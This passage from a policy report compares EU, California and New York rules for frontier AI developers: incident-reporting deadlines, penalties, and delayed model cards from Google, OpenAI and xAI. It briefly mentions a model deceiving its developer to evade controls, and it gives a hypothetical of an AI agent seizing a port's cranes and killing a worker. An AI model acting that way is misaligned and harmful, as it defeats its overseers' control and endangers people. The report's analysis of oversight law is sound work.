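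Omitting information can break the law even if the developer had grounds to redact it, because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An accurate statement can still mislead, for instance if a developer reports that a model failed every test of weapons knowledge but leaves out that it refused to answer. However, both laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect most honest mistakes.

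### Reporting incidents

Once a model is in use, developers also have to report serious accidents and attacks. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm and run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What happened | EU Code | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it meets the state definition | Only if it meets the state definition |
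| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days for access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days if the cause was loss of control, or access to or theft of weights | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Only if it meets the state definition | Only if it meets the state definition |
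| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, materially raising catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Both states also require a report on any harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes reality. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Department of Financial Services in New York.

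According to the text from the New York State Senate, New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident. If engineers find logs with convincing evidence of an incident on a Monday but take ten days to finish their investigation, New York's deadline is that Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. A company subject to both laws should use New York's rule.

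Suppose an AI agent seizes control of a European port's cranes, puts the port out of action and drops a container on a worker, who dies. The developer learns of its model's role on a Monday. If the damage to the port counts as irreversible, the first EU report is due on Wednesday, even though the Code allows ten days for a death. New York's report is due on Thursday, and California's is due 15 days after the discovery. If the cranes are still moving and people are in danger, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. If nobody had been hurt, the developer might not have had to report to New York or California at all.

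The state definition is so narrow that a thief could copy a frontier model's weights and put them on sale without triggering a report in California or New York, as long as nobody died or was injured as a result. The Code is stricter because it treats theft of the weights as a serious breach in itself. It also covers cyberattacks, so an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face would have to be reported within five days, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models in testing. In California, such a break-in would have to be reported only if it caused a harm on the state's list or the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

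The first EU report on an incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The developer can say what it doesn't yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. The final report needs an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

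The public sees little of this because incident reports in both states are exempt from public records laws. California's first summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's will follow a year later. California's summary must be anonymous and aggregated. Since the law covers few companies, a detailed description could identify the one involved, so the summary may contain little more than numbers.

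### Penalties

The EU has the largest penalties. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's duties or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code itself carries no fines, but it benefits signatories because, as CSET explains, regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A signatory that misses the Code's deadlines weakens that assumption and may have to prove its compliance in another way.

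California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states cover only large developers.

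New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details, to renew it every two years, and to pay a share of the cost of running the system. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that missing the filing or the payment can cost $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open and that on November 17 the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law.

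The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. Paying the state penalty would be far cheaper than delaying a launch by a week to finish a proper report. The better deterrents in the United States are probably embarrassment, customers who ask for the report, and the risk that a false statement will turn up in another lawsuit.

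*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting developers choose their tests. Since this approach depends on developers' reports, there is also reason to set higher penalties for missing or false ones.

### Late and missing reports

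Three releases in 2025 show why legislators stopped relying on voluntary reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Outside experts called the card sparse and pointed out that it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google denied this.

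Google's explanation was weak because people could use the model whatever the company called it. SB 53 has no general exception for experimental releases, but it does exempt a release whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to describe a public trial that way. The exemption makes sense for a few hundred testers under contract, but a court should be sceptical if the testers are paying subscribers or the general public.

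OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. It later added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass its o3 model. This was a better reason than Google's, since a weaker model may add little risk. But OpenAI decided for itself which models needed a card, and readers had to trust its comparison. SB 53 covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer has a stronger one. The Code would require a Model Report even under its shortcut for similarly safe models.

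xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card, and published one in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public. xAI gave no detailed explanation at the time, though its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had results it could have summarised on the day of release. Today a large developer that did the same with a model above the threshold would break California law, however good its tests were.

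Reporting seems to have improved in 2026, at least at two of the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for their main models throughout the second half of the year, and disputes are now about what the cards contain rather than whether they exist. The Midas Project, for example, based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly on OpenAI's own system card. The law is probably only partly responsible for the improvement, because both companies usually published cards before it took effect.

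The record of two companies doesn't show that the whole industry reports on time. Neither the Code nor the state laws require a regulator to publish a list of late or missing reports, so outsiders have to keep their own. The transparency report must state the model's release date, which a reviewer can compare with the date the report first appeared online. Saving that first version is useful because developers sometimes revise their cards after release, as OpenAI did with Astra's.
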